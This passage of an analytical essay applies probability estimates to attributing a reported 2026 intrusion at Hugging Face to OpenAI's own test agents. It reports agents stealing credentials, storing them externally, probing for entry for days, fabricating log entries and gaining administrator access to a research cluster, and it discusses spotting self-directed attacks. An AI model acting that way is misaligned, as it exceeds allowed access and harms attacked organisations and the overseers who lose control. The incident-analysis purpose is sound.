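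An agent's restraint is harder to interpret. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This makes sabotage less likely, but not espionage, because a careful spy would also avoid causing damage.

The four explanations leave out a self-directed attack, in which an agent pursues its own aims. With a prior of one in 10,000 and the same ratios as a company's own agents, it would have had a probability of about 0.06% on 16 July. The public clues can't separate these two explanations, because an agent with its own aims could also take internal data and leave decoys. Activity that continued after the task ended would help to identify a self-directed attack, although it could also come from a person who had found the agent's stolen passwords. Shivam describes agents that kept looking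 for new ways in for days, but their tests were still running. A victim can see how long an intruder stays but not when its task ended, so the investigator needs the start and end times of the run from the developer.

Matching records at the developer, OpenAI, settled the July case. On 20 July, while investigating an alert on its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It had also found the same outside account, and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers, in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible.

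The server name alone would have been weaker evidence, since a criminal who had broken into OpenAI could have attacked Hugging Face from there. OpenAI's records of the test runs ruled that out because they linked the stolen credentials to agents that OpenAI itself had started.

OpenAI and Hugging Face could have found the link three days earlier if they had compared account names on 17 July. OpenAI was in touch with Hugging Face from that day, but as a possible victim. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) also noted on 20 July that Hugging Face had not publicly shared its indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others search their own logs.

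Some people doubted the attribution even after OpenAI's announcement. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat the story as marketing until someone independent had corroborated it. Willison (2026) replied in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that a publicity stunt would have needed Hugging Face to take part. The matching credentials support his argument. SANS's advice was still sound for the first day or two, when readers had only the companies' statements.

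### Clues that don't

Speed, volume and machine-written code are evidence that an AI was involved, but they don't show who sent the AI. This is why "thousands of actions" scored 1 in every column.

Security chiefs' checklists have the same limit. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists signs of an AI-driven attack, including parallel execution, repeated actions and made-up entries in the logs. These signs help distinguish an agent from a human hacker, but they are less useful for telling whether the agent acted on its own, because the agents that GTG-1002 aimed at its victims also made things up.

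The methods of attack don't help much either in judging whether an AI system acted on its own. The SANS article calls the techniques used at Hugging Face mundane, a combination of exposed passwords and unknown software flaws that any defender would recognise. An agent has to get past the same defences whether it is looking for test answers or money.

### Are such priors too soft to use?

One objection is that these numbers are guesses, and multiplying guesses gives an answer that looks precise but shouldn't be trusted. Two analysts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how likely it was, on 15 July, that a company's own agents were responsible. The ratios are no more certain. If the decoy ratio for a company's own agents had been 0.1 instead of 0.5, the answer for 16 July would have been under 3% instead of 12%.

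The objection is right about the single figure of 12%. A range is more useful because it shows which evidence would lead the two analysts to agree. The table shows how the evidence changes three prior probabilities that a company's own agents were responsible. It assumes that a company's agents are 100 times as likely as criminals to take only benchmark material, a researcher's tool 20 times as likely, and a state twice as likely. It also assumes that the matching records are 1,000 times as likely if the agents were OpenAI's own.

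| Evidence included | Prior of 0.5% | Prior of 2% | Prior of 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public clues of 16 July | 3% | 12% | 26% |
| Customer data taken was all benchmark material | 56% | 84% | 93% |
| Records match at OpenAI | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

After the first row, the two analysts still disagree by a factor of eight. After the second, both think a company's own agents are the most likely explanation, and after the third, their different starting points no longer affect the conclusion. An investigator who had drawn up this table on 16 July would have known to find out what the intruder had read, and then to ask AI developers to search their logs.

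The range can also be enough to decide whether a check is worthwhile. Suppose a search of one developer's logs costs $10,000, and finding the source a few days sooner saves $1 million. The search pays if the chance of finding the source there is above 1%. If five developers have to search, the threshold for the whole group is 5%, so the analyst who starts from 0.5% would no longer search, but the other two would. Because their disagreement now affects the decision, it makes sense to look at the benchmark files first. Delay mattered in July, as OpenAI's agents went on to gain administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

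A public accusation requires far more certainty than a log search does, and none of the estimates for 16 July would have justified naming OpenAI or a state. An analyst who publishes a range should date it and keep the old versions. Discussing OpenAI's updates to its account of the attack, Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a dated correction preserves what an organisation knew at the time and why its view changed. For an estimate of this kind, the dated versions are also the only way to check later whether the analyst's priors were good.
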